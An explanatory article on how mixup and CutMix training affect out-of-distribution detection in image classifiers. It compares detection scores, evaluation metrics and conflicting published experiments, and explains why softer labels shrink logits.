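# Mixup and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs

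## Background: mixup, detection scores and kinds of shift

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes. If a picture belongs to none of them, the classifier still picks one, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. An in-distribution (ID) input is of the kind the classifier was trained on. An OOD input comes from a different source and, in the usual sense of the term, belongs to none of the trained classes. Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of examples together with their labels. Its inventors wanted networks that memorize less and generalize better. Researchers have since tried mixup as an aid to OOD detection, with conflicting results.

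### How mixup works

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, gave the method in two lines. Training picks two examples at random, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), picks a weight λ between 0 and 1, and builds one artificial example from them:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here x is the array of pixel values and y is a "one-hot" label, a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck. If the first image is a cat, the second is a dog and λ = 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The labels (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) become (0.7, 0.3, 0). The result looks like a cat with a faint dog showing through, and the loss on it is lowest when the network outputs 70% cat and 30% dog. CutMix, a common variant, pastes a rectangle of one image into the other and mixes the labels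 in proportion to the area each image covers.

The weight λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5 and whose shape depends on α. When α is small, nearly all draws land close to 0 or 1. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of them give one image more than 90% of the weight, so most blends look much like one of the original images. As α approaches zero, mixup becomes ordinary training. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. At α = 10, the draws cluster around 0.5, and most blends look like neither original. On ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues got their accuracy gains with α between 0.1 and 0.4, and large values made the network underfit.

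Strong blending risks manifold intrusion, in which a mixed example resembles a real one but carries a conflicting label. For instance, a blend of two handwritten digits might look like a third digit. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) link this effect to the under-confidence they saw at large α.

Ordinary training follows the principle of empirical risk minimization. It looks for the function f with the lowest average loss ℓ over the n real examples:

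R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This checks f only at n points, and a large network can bring the sum close to zero by memorizing them. Vicinal risk minimization puts a neighborhood (a "vicinity") around each example and averages the loss over m artificial examples from those neighborhoods:

Rᵥ(f) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), ỹᵢ)

Image classifiers are commonly trained on flipped or slightly rotated copies of an image, which keep the original label. Mixup is more unusual because it blends pairs of examples, including examples from different classes, and blends their labels too.

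Mixup and ordinary training need not have the same solution. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with one input variable, where a quarter of the examples at x = −1 are positive, as are three quarters of those at x = 1. A logistic curve with slope log 3 fits these frequencies exactly, and ordinary training finds that slope. Under mixup with α = 1, the expected gradient at the same slope is positive, so a flatter curve has a lower loss. This is because, between the two points, the average blended label rises in a straight line from 1/4 to 3/4, while the logistic curve bends away from that line. Flattening the curve reduces this mismatch but makes the probabilities at the real data less extreme, and a model with only two parameters cannot avoid this tradeoff. For sufficiently flexible classifiers, *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of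 Mixup-style Training* (2021) proves that mixup also minimizes the empirical risk under mild conditions on the data, and constructs an example where it does not.

### Detectors and their scores

An OOD detector consists of a score S(x) and a threshold τ. It accepts an input as ID if S(x) ≥ τ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Practitioners typically set τ so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires no OOD examples.

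Most scores start from the logits, the raw numbers z₁, z₂, … that the network outputs, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The table shows four scores for two made-up inputs to a three-class network.

| Score | Formula | Logits (10, 5, 5) | Logits (5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (maximum softmax probability) | maxₖ pₖ | 0.987 | 0.987 |
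| Entropy (lower means more ID-like) | −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| MLS (maximum logit score) | maxₖ zₖ | 10 | 5 |
| Energy | log Σₖ exp(zₖ) | 10.01 | 5.01 |

Subtracting 5 from every logit lowers both MLS and energy by 5 but leaves the MSP and the entropy unchanged. Because log MSP = MLS − energy, the MSP depends only on how far the top logit stands above the others, not on their overall level.

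Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue from this identity that the MSP discards something useful. They show a real pair from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. An ID photograph had an MSP of 1.0 and an OOD picture of a house number had 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. (Liu and colleagues define energy with the opposite sign and use its negative as the score. The table follows the score.)

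Of the four scores, the MSP is the oldest OOD baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it after observing that OOD inputs tend to get a lower top probability than correctly classified ID inputs. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued for the maximum logit when there are many similar classes. A classifier may split the probability for an ordinary dog among several similar breeds, and the low MSP then reflects doubt about the breed rather than unfamiliarity. However, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) prefers a softmax score for models that match images to text, on the grounds that the maximum logit ignores all the other classes.

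Other scores bypass the logits and use the network's internal features, usually the numbers in its second-to-last layer. The k-nearest-neighbor (KNN) score, from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, is

S(x) = −‖h(x) − h₍ₖ₎‖

where h(x) is the input's feature vector scaled to length one and h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest vector among the training examples. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures the distance to the nearest class average instead, after allowing for how the features vary and correlate within classes. ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, is an MSP with two changes: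 it divides the logits by a constant (as large as 1,000) and first nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to lift ID images more than OOD ones.

### Measuring separation

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because, when OOD inputs are rare, a detector that never flags anything scores well. The standard alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

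Suppose three ID inputs have scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs have scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. The ID input has the higher score in eight of the nine ID–OOD pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only three ID inputs, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so τ = 0.6. It then also accepts the OOD input at 0.7, and FPR95 is one third. AUROC summarizes every threshold, including many that nobody would use, whereas FPR95 uses a single threshold and can depend heavily on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores.

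The second number depends on which class is treated as positive. The definition above uses ID, as do Liang and colleagues and most later papers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, uses OOD, so its figure is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Both versions happen to give one third in the example. If the ID score of 0.8 were 0.65 instead, the ID-positive version would still give one third, but the OOD-positive version would give two thirds. AUROC is the same under either convention.

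### Why calibration is something else

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence. It then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Thulasidasan and colleagues reported that mixup improves calibration, but better calibration does not by itself imply better OOD detection.

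Calibration compares confidence with correctness, normally on ID data alone, while detection depends on the order of ID and OOD scores, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a classifier that is right on 80% of ID inputs and gives every input, ID or OOD, a confidence of exactly 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on ID data, but its AUROC is 50%. Conversely, if all six scores in the example above are halved, they may be badly wrong as confidences, but their order doesn't change and the AUROC is still 8/9.

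Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier for handwritten digits gave images of pure Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, far too high for a probability of being correct. The AUROC for telling digits from that noise was still 90%, because real digits mostly got even higher confidence. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), by contrast, an extra training term improved ID calibration but not OOD detection. Training the network to be unconfident on OOD examples did improve detection. Lower confidence on OOD inputs therefore helps detection only if mixup lowers confidence on ID inputs by less.

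### Kinds of shift

Inputs can differ from the training data in several ways, and a score that detects one kind of difference may miss another. The main distinction is between semantic shift, where the input belongs to a new class, and covariate shift, where the class is familiar but its appearance has changed.

New classes vary in how closely they resemble the old ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of an apple is near-OOD because it is still a small color picture of a single object. A handwritten digit is far-OOD. It differs in style as well as content, and *OpenOOD* (2022) includes the difference in style in its definition of far-OOD. Fine-grained new classes are among the hardest to detect. For example, a network trained on some species of bird may receive an unseen species with the same general shape and kind of background, perhaps distinguishable only by its markings. *Mixture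 Outlier Exposure* (2021) studies this setting.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) gives a practical example of covariate shift, in which a system learns to recognize COVID-19 from one source's chest X-rays and then receives chest X-rays from another hospital's machines. The system should accept and classify the new images. A detector that flags them is responding to the change in scanner rather than to the patient's condition. The terminology is confusing because many papers use "OOD generalization" or "OOD robustness" to mean accuracy under covariate shift. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that detection and generalization are different problems with very different methods. Improvement in one is therefore not evidence of improvement in the other.

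Noise images contain no object. Liang and colleagues made theirs by drawing each pixel value independently at random. A person can easily tell that these images are out of distribution, but a network can give them high confidence, as with the digit classifier.

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has deliberately perturbed. The attacker calculates which tiny pixel changes most increase the classifier's loss and adds them, so that a picture of a cat looks the same to a person but the network's answer changes. ODIN's nudge uses the same calculation to reduce the loss instead. Lee and colleagues tested their score on both new classes and adversarial examples, and noted that most earlier work had tried only one of the two.

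### Where mixing can enter

Mixing can affect detection at three points. The most direct is classifier training. A developer trains on blended examples to improve accuracy, then computes an ordinary score such as MSP or KNN, and any effect on detection is a by-product.

A developer can also use blends as artificial outliers. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain on a supplied set of outlier examples, but good outliers can be hard to collect. Yang and colleagues create substitutes by applying mixup to the training images. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* blends training images with outliers collected elsewhere, to fill the space between the two. Both methods use the same formula for x̃ as ordinary mixup, but they treat the blend as something the detector should reject rather than as a legitimate example with a two-class label.

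The third use does not change the trained network. MixDiff, from *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024), blends the test image with another image and measures how the classifier's output changes. If the network has labeled the test image a bus with high confidence, MixDiff applies the same blend to an image of an actual bus and compares the two changes. The method relies on the observation that the score for "bus" tends to drop less under blending when the image contains a bus.

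## Conflicting measurements of classifiers trained with mixup and CutMix

Researchers first tested mixup-trained classifiers as OOD detectors in 2019, and the results conflicted on whether mixup helps or hurts. In one experiment, mixup improved detection slightly for new classes and greatly for noise images. In another, it made detection much worse for both, while CutMix improved it. Later, larger comparisons mostly show that mixup worsens detection, though usually far less than in the second experiment. CutMix improves detection in some of these comparisons but not in others.

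### A gain on STL-10

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their OOD inputs were photographs from ImageNet classes the network had not seen, and images of Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training set. They set α to 0.4 and measured the top softmax probability.

They also tested two alternatives to mixup. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's logits by a constant T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out in-distribution data. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network at test time and averages the outputs of several passes (ten in this case).

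| Method | AUROC on unseen ImageNet classes (%) | AUROC on Gaussian noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.57 | 73.28 |
| Mixup (α = 0.4) | 83.28 | 95.93 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.93 | 70.57 |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2 | 54.2 |

The gain on unseen classes is under three points and was measured on one network and one training set, with no error bars. The gain on noise is much larger.

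The figures for temperature scaling are strange, because the method leaves the network itself unchanged. Thulasidasan and colleagues explain them by noting that scaling lowers confidence on both ID and OOD inputs. That cannot be the whole explanation, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Temperature scaling can change the order of the MSPs, but only when there are more than two classes. For example, an input with logits (5, 3.5, 3.5) has an MSP of 0.69 at T = 1, slightly above the 0.68 of an input with logits (5, 4.2, 1). At T = 2 their MSPs are 0.51 and 0.55, so the second input ranks higher.

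A fall from 80.57% to 56.2% would require a lot of this reordering. It would also be surprising, because ODIN uses the same kind of division to improve detection. The evaluation may contain an error, but the published figures are not enough to tell. It is safer to compare mixup with ordinary training.

The same paper includes a test of what happens far from the training data. Every blend that mixup makes lies in the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. To leave it, Thulasidasan and colleagues took an image x and moved it in a random direction d̂:

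x′ = x + μd̂

As μ grew and the images became noisier, the ordinary network's confidence fell at first and then rose again, so a detector with a fixed threshold would accept some of the most distorted images. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually, roughly in step with its accuracy. At μ = 100 it still classified about 25% of the images correctly, while the ordinary network's accuracy was 10%, no better than chance. The temperature-scaled network's confidence fell quickly, even at μ = 0.01, where the images were still largely intact.

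This result is encouraging for mixup, but the experiment tests covariate shift more than new classes, because each image starts as a photograph of a known class. It also measures accuracy, confidence and entropy rather than AUROC. In addition, μ does not mark the point where an image leaves the convex hull of the training images. Even an unmodified test photograph would almost always lie outside that hull, because STL-10 has only 5,000 labeled training images, each with 27,648 pixel values.

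### A collapse on CIFAR-100

In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result for mixup. They trained PyramidNet-200, a far deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used the MSP as the score. Five of their seven OOD sets contained photographs: cropped and resized versions of both Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and LSUN (scenes such as bedrooms), and iSUN (more scenes). The other two contained noise. The table gives the AUROC for each set in percent. Cutout, a related training method, blanks out a rectangle of the image and leaves the label unchanged.

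| OOD set | Ordinary | Mixup | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 88.9 | 71.6 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 84.2 | 56.8 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 86.5 | 76.3 | 85.7 | 90.3 |
| LSUN, resized | 86.4 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 93.7 |
| iSUN | 85.1 | 57.0 | 82.8 | 93.0 |
| Uniform noise | 89.2 | 0.8 | 35.6 | 99.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 90.7 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 99.7 |
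| Average | 87.3 | 49.3 | 68.7 | 94.4 |

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and an AUROC near zero means that the ranking is reversed. At 0.8%, the mixup network gave the noise image higher confidence than the photograph in about 99 of every 100 pairs. Changing the sign of the score would raise this AUROC to 99.2%, but it would also lower the AUROC on cropped LSUN images from 76.3% to 23.7%. A developer who does not know what kind of OOD input will arrive cannot choose the right sign in advance.

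Although the ordinary network scored 89.2% on uniform noise, it accepted every uniform-noise image at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The mixup network did the same, while the CutMix network rejected every noise image.

Noise explains only part of the drop in mixup's average. Over just the five sets of photographs, the averages are 86.2% for ordinary training, 64.1% for mixup and 92.3% for CutMix. Cutout, by contrast, lowered the average on photographs by only about two points but reversed the ranking on both kinds of noise. A network can therefore fail on noise even when its training does not mix labels, and results on noise are a poor guide to results on photographs.

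Image preparation also affected the results. The mixup network's AUROC was about 15 points lower on resized Tiny ImageNet images than on cropped ones, and about 17 points lower for LSUN. The corresponding differences for the ordinary network were 4.7 and 0.1 points. The resized and cropped images come from the same collections, so the mixup network's score depended strongly on something other than the classes shown.

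### One experiment in two papers

A second paper, *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2019), appears to confirm these results. It reports detection errors of 18.05% for ordinary training, 39.09% for mixup and 10.95% for CutMix. Detection error is the average of the share of ID inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted, at the best threshold for each network.

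However, the two papers should count as one experiment. They have the same six authors and use the same architecture, training data and OOD sets. Yun and colleagues also list detection accuracy for each set, and subtracting the averages from 100% gives the same three errors, up to rounding.

The second paper helps to identify α. Yun and colleagues tried α values of 0.5 and 1.0 for mixup but didn't say which they used in the OOD test. Chun and colleagues list a classification error of 15.63% for their mixup network, which matches the earlier paper's result at α = 1.0.

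It adds combinations of methods. Label smoothing moves a little of each label's weight from the true class to the others. ShakeDrop adds random disturbances to the network's internal features during training. The table gives detection errors in percent, so lower is better.

| Training | Alone | With label smoothing | With ShakeDrop | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.05 | 17.59 | 19.76 | 25.59 |
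| Mixup | 39.09 | 28.56 | 22.92 | 18.54 |
| CutMix | 10.95 | 13.56 | 19.82 | 18.89 |

Each addition to the training recipe helped mixup and hurt CutMix. With both additions, the large difference between the two methods in the original comparison disappeared, and neither method did better than ordinary training without the additions.

Label smoothing also raised the mixup network's calibration error from 7.89% to 15.20% while lowering its detection error by more than ten points, so calibration and detection again moved in opposite directions. The improvement in detection may have come entirely from the noise sets. The plain mixup network's detection error was about 50% on each of them, so perfect detection of noise alone would have lowered the seven-set average by about 14 points. Chun and colleagues give only averages for the combinations, so their results don't show how much label smoothing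 helped on photographs. The 20-point improvement from both additions is too large to have come from the noise sets alone.

### Smaller losses in a broader comparison

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, disputed the finding of Thulasidasan and colleagues. Their paper proposes a modified form of mixup, but it also compares ordinary training with the original method. They trained WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and averaged each result over five training runs. They chose α by validation accuracy, which gave 0.3 for all four combinations of architecture and dataset. One of the OOD sets was SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers.

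The table gives their AUROCs in percent. The CutMix results come from a preliminary analysis in the paper's appendix.

| ID → OOD | WideResNet: ordinary | WideResNet: mixup | WideResNet: CutMix | ResNet-50: ordinary | ResNet-50: mixup | ResNet-50: CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | 88.65 | 88.61 | 84.24 | 85.88 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 96.00 | 87.53 | 92.25 | 93.20 | 89.40 | 83.03 |
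| CIFAR-10 → Tiny ImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | 91.70 | 87.82 | 84.89 | 87.43 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 78.37 | 79.06 | 79.33 | 77.02 | 77.78 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 79.68 | 78.68 | 85.22 | 82.45 | 76.86 | 85.39 |
| CIFAR-100 → Tiny ImageNet | 80.99 | 80.61 | 81.07 | 79.89 | 80.14 | 80.33 |

Mixup lowered AUROC in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The average drop was about 4.6 points with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and about 2 points with CIFAR-100. None of the drops was nearly as large as the one in the CutMix paper. Compared with ordinary training, CutMix raised AUROC in six comparisons and lowered it in six, with changes ranging from a gain of 5.5 points to a drop of 10.2.

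Pinto and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured 55.97% for ordinary training and 55.54% for mixup with α = 0.1. The OOD set was ImageNet-O, which consists of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, selected because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. Both networks did little better than guessing, so this comparison could hardly have shown a large effect in either direction.

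Pinto and colleagues picked the score that worked best for each training method. They used entropy for mixup and, for most of the others, a score that ranks inputs exactly as energy does. That score "damages the performance" of mixup. The table therefore shows mixup at close to its best, and mixup would have lost by more if they had used the energy-like score throughout.

Mixup did improve the classifiers' accuracy. The WideResNet's rose from 96.14% to 97.01% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.60% to 81.68% on artificially corrupted versions of the same images, such as blurred or noisy ones. But mixup also made the network worse at flagging images of unknown classes, which Pinto and colleagues attribute to high entropy on both ID and OOD inputs.

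### Results from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the 2019 experiments exactly. The closest thing to a large replication is *One Model, Many Behaviors* by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026). They gathered 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes and ran 21 detectors on each. Their eight OOD sets ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

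| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Mean FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.19 | 3.62 | 42.05 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 20.40 | 52.89 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 58.89 |

Mixup and CutMix both made the classifier more accurate but made the detectors worse on average. CutMix, which clearly did best in 2019, did worse than mixup in these tests. The calibration errors also contradict the improvement that Thulasidasan and colleagues found, including on ImageNet. The tests used the OpenOOD software, so the FPR95 figures probably follow its convention of treating OOD inputs as positive.

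The results behind these means vary widely, with a standard deviation of 24 to 28 points for each FPR95 figure across detectors and OOD sets. Krumpl and colleagues found that the particular pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, compared with about 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. The average effect of mixup therefore depends heavily on which detectors are included.

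*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) shows the same dependence in a smaller comparison. Adding mixup lowered AUROC by 3.61% for the MSP, 15.34% for energy and 20.95% for ODIN, but raised it by 2.54% for KNN. The drop for the MSP is of the same order as those Pinto and colleagues found.

*Informed Mixing* (2025) reports a more favorable result in open-set recognition, a form of OOD detection in which the unknown classes often come from the same dataset as the known ones. It compares mixup, CutMix and a new method, GradMix, with training that uses no extra augmentation. GradMix relies on attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the network's output. It raised AUROC by more than 3% under both test protocols, averaged over five trials. The paper also varies α for mixup and CutMix, and reports that more advanced and stronger augmentation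 can bring larger gains. These results are evidence against a general rule that mixing harms detection, although the largest gains came from GradMix rather than mixup.

### What could explain the disagreement

The three early experiments differ in almost every respect. The last row of the table gives the change in AUROC from ordinary training to mixup.

| | Thulasidasan and colleagues | Yun and colleagues | Pinto and colleagues |
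|---|---|---|---|
| ID data | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet |
| Network | VGG-16 | PyramidNet-200 | WideResNet-28-10, ResNet-50 |
| α | 0.4 | Probably 1.0 | 0.3 (CIFAR), 0.1 (ImageNet) |
| Score for mixup | MSP | MSP | Entropy |
| Change in AUROC (points) | +2.7 and +22.7 | −10.2 to −88.4 | −8.5 to +0.3 |

The choice of score cannot explain why the two 2019 experiments disagree, because both used the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It may explain part of the difference between the CutMix paper and Pinto and colleagues, but probably not much, because MSP and entropy are both computed from the softmax probabilities, and Pinto and colleagues found MSP only slightly worse than entropy in many cases.

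α is a stronger candidate for explaining that difference. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data, mixup lowered detection performance by 17 to 27 points in the CutMix paper, probably at α = 1.0, but barely lowered it at α = 0.3 in the later paper. At α = 1.0, far more of the training images are heavy blends. However, none of the three papers reports OOD detection at more than one value of α. Pinto and colleagues did vary α when measuring accuracy, and the WideResNet's validation accuracy on CIFAR-100 barely changed, from 81.06% at α = 0.3 to 80.66% at α = 1. A developer who tuned α for accuracy alone could easily miss a large effect on detection. But α does not explain why mixup improved detection on STL-10 at α = 0.4 and worsened it on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3.

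The training data may matter more for that contrast. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, but STL-10 has only 500 labeled training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. An ordinary network can easily memorize such a small set, and mixup may have helped by making that harder. The OOD images also differed. STL-10's labeled photographs were taken from ImageNet, so the unseen ImageNet classes differed from them in content but hardly in source. None of these papers varied the size of the training set or tested STL-10 with another network.

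How much mixup harms detection depends on the architecture and the rest of the training recipe. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, mixup lowered detection performance by 1 point for the WideResNet and 5.6 points for the ResNet-50. In the experiments with label smoothing and ShakeDrop, mixup's detection error changed by up to 20 points with the architecture held fixed. Training length also differed, at 200 epochs (passes through the training data) for VGG-16, 300 for PyramidNet-200 and 350 for the CIFAR networks of Pinto and colleagues. No one has trained PyramidNet-200 and VGG-16 under a common recipe to see which of these differences matters.

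The widest disagreement, 95.93% against 23.4% on Gaussian noise, may partly reflect chance. Noise images differ only in random detail, so a network is likely to give nearly all of them similar outputs. AUROC then depends on where that cluster falls among the ID scores, and a modest change in training could move the cluster from one end to the other. The noise may also have differed, since Thulasidasan and colleagues matched theirs to the training images while Yun and colleagues followed earlier benchmarks. Neither paper shows how much its noise results vary between training runs, and Pinto and colleagues, who averaged over five runs, did not test on noise.

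## Why mixup shrinks the gap, and which scores suffer

Mixup and label smoothing both train a network on labels that give the true class less than full weight. This weakens the pressure to produce large logits, and in practice the logits for familiar images shrink by a larger proportion than those for unfamiliar ones. Scores that depend on the size of the logits, such as MLS and energy, then separate the two groups less well. Scores based on distances between features are usually affected much less. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this mechanism. It investigates why the newer, more accurate classifiers in a popular software library were worse at OOD detection than the older ones.

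### From softer labels to smaller logits

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss L, whose gradient on each logit is simple. If pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and yₖ is the weight that the label gives to it, then

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a logit rises when the network's probability for its class is below the label's weight and falls when the probability is above that weight.

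Suppose the network gives the classes from the earlier example, cat, dog and truck, probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. For an ordinary cat image, with label (1, 0, 0), the cat logit gets an upward push of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. For a blended image with label (0.7, 0.3, 0) and the same probabilities, the push is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so the cat logit falls.

Training on an ordinary cat label keeps raising the cat logit however confident the network is, because no finite logits give a probability of exactly 1. With the blended label, the increase stops once the network predicts 70% cat and 30% dog, where the cat logit is only log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above the dog logit.

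Label smoothing has a similar stopping point. It takes a fraction β of the label's weight and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With β = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the true class gets a weight of 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001. Training stops widening the gap when the top logit is log(9,001), or about 9.1, above the rest.

Mixup and label smoothing are closely related. Suppose the three classes are equally common and mixup gives a cat image 70% of the weight. Averaged over all possible partner images, the label is 80% cat, 10% dog and 10% truck, which is what label smoothing gives at β = 0.3. Unlike label smoothing, mixup also changes the image, so a network could in principle learn to be less certain about blends and stay confident about ordinary photographs.

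Xiong and colleagues prove that, in a single training step, the largest logit rises by no more under label smoothing or mixup than under ordinary labels. The gradient formula shows that we should expect this for label smoothing only when the top class is the labeled class. If the network has picked a wrong class, smoothing raises that class's label from 0 to β/K, which pushes its logit up slightly. Mixup has the same condition, and blending must also not lower the network's probability for the top class by more than it lowers the label. The result therefore fits images that the network already classifies correctly, which are usually most of them late in training.

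### When smaller logits do harm

Smaller logits do not harm detection by themselves. Subtracting 5 from every image's top logit, or cutting every positive top logit by 40%, leaves the ranking and therefore the AUROC unchanged. Detection gets worse only if the ID logits fall by a larger proportion than the OOD logits, as in the second row of this table of invented numbers.

| Change to the top logits | ID | OOD | ID–OOD pairs in the right order |
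|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 14 | 12, 10 | 4 of 4 |
| ID cut by 40%, OOD by 20% | 12, 8.4 | 9.6, 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Both cut by 40% | 12, 8.4 | 7.2, 6 | 4 of 4 |
| ID cut by 20%, OOD by 40% | 16, 11.2 | 7.2, 6 | 4 of 4 |

In the second row, the weaker ID image drops below the stronger OOD image, and the AUROC falls from 100% to 75%.

Xiong and colleagues prove the general version. Let r_ID and r_OOD be the proportions by which the two kinds of logit fall. A pair that was in the right order stays that way only if

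OOD logit ≤ (1 − q) × ID logit, where q = (r_ID − r_OOD) / (1 − r_OOD)

and both logits are the original ones. In the example q is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so an OOD logit has to be at most 75% of the ID logit it is compared with. For the ID logit of 14 the limit is 10.5, which the OOD logit of 10 meets and the OOD logit of 12 does not. The larger q is, the more pairs switch order.

The proof assumes that ID logits fall by a larger percentage than OOD logits. Xiong and colleagues support this assumption with measurements of networks trained on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Both label smoothing and mixup reduced the top logits by a larger percentage on ID images than on OOD images. The opposite pattern, shown in the last row of the table, is also mathematically possible, and mixup would then widen the gap. The improvement on STL-10 in 2019 is therefore compatible with the theory, although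 nobody has checked whether the logits in that experiment behaved this way.

A second set of measurements suggests why ID logits might fall more. Xiong and colleagues compared the top logits of blended ID images with those of ordinary ID and OOD images. The closer a blend was to half and half, the harder it was to tell from an OOD image and the easier to tell from an ID image. They conclude that training with mixup makes blends harder to separate from ID images. Since blends near half and half have logits similar to those of OOD inputs, mixup probably makes OOD inputs harder to separate from ID images too. This last inference relies on the similarity in logits, even though a blend of two known classes differs from a photograph of a new class.

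### Changing one ingredient at a time

The library that Xiong and colleagues studied is torchvision, a standard source of ready-trained image classifiers. It offers two sets of weights for many architectures. The v1 weights come from a simple recipe with random crops and flips. The v2 recipe adds several things at once:

- mixup and label smoothing, which change the labels;
- random erasing, which blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen change, such as a shift in brightness, at a random strength;
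- longer training, a different weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and a running average of the network's weights.

To separate these, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on ImageNet-200, adding one ingredient at a time to the v1 recipe. They averaged AUROC over near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

With the MLS score, label smoothing and mixup each clearly worsened detection. Mixup lowered AUROC from 87.00% to 84.00% and raised FPR95 from 46.90% to 57.81%, while accuracy rose from 86.37% to 86.87%. Random erasing, TrivialAugment and the three changes that do not involve the training images barely affected detection. Combining all four changes to images and labels lowered AUROC by about as much as the whole v2 recipe, which gave 82.78% when trained for the same number of epochs as v1.

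With the KNN score, no single ingredient changed AUROC by more than about one point. The v1 network scored 86.54% with KNN, slightly less than with MLS. After mixup training, KNN did better than MLS, because MLS had lost three points and KNN had hardly changed.

The ImageNet-200 comparison is stronger evidence about mixup than a comparison of finished v1 and v2 networks, because the architecture, data and other settings stay fixed. However, it has no separate result for CutMix, which Krumpl and colleagues also list as part of the v2 recipe.

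### Retraining only the last layer

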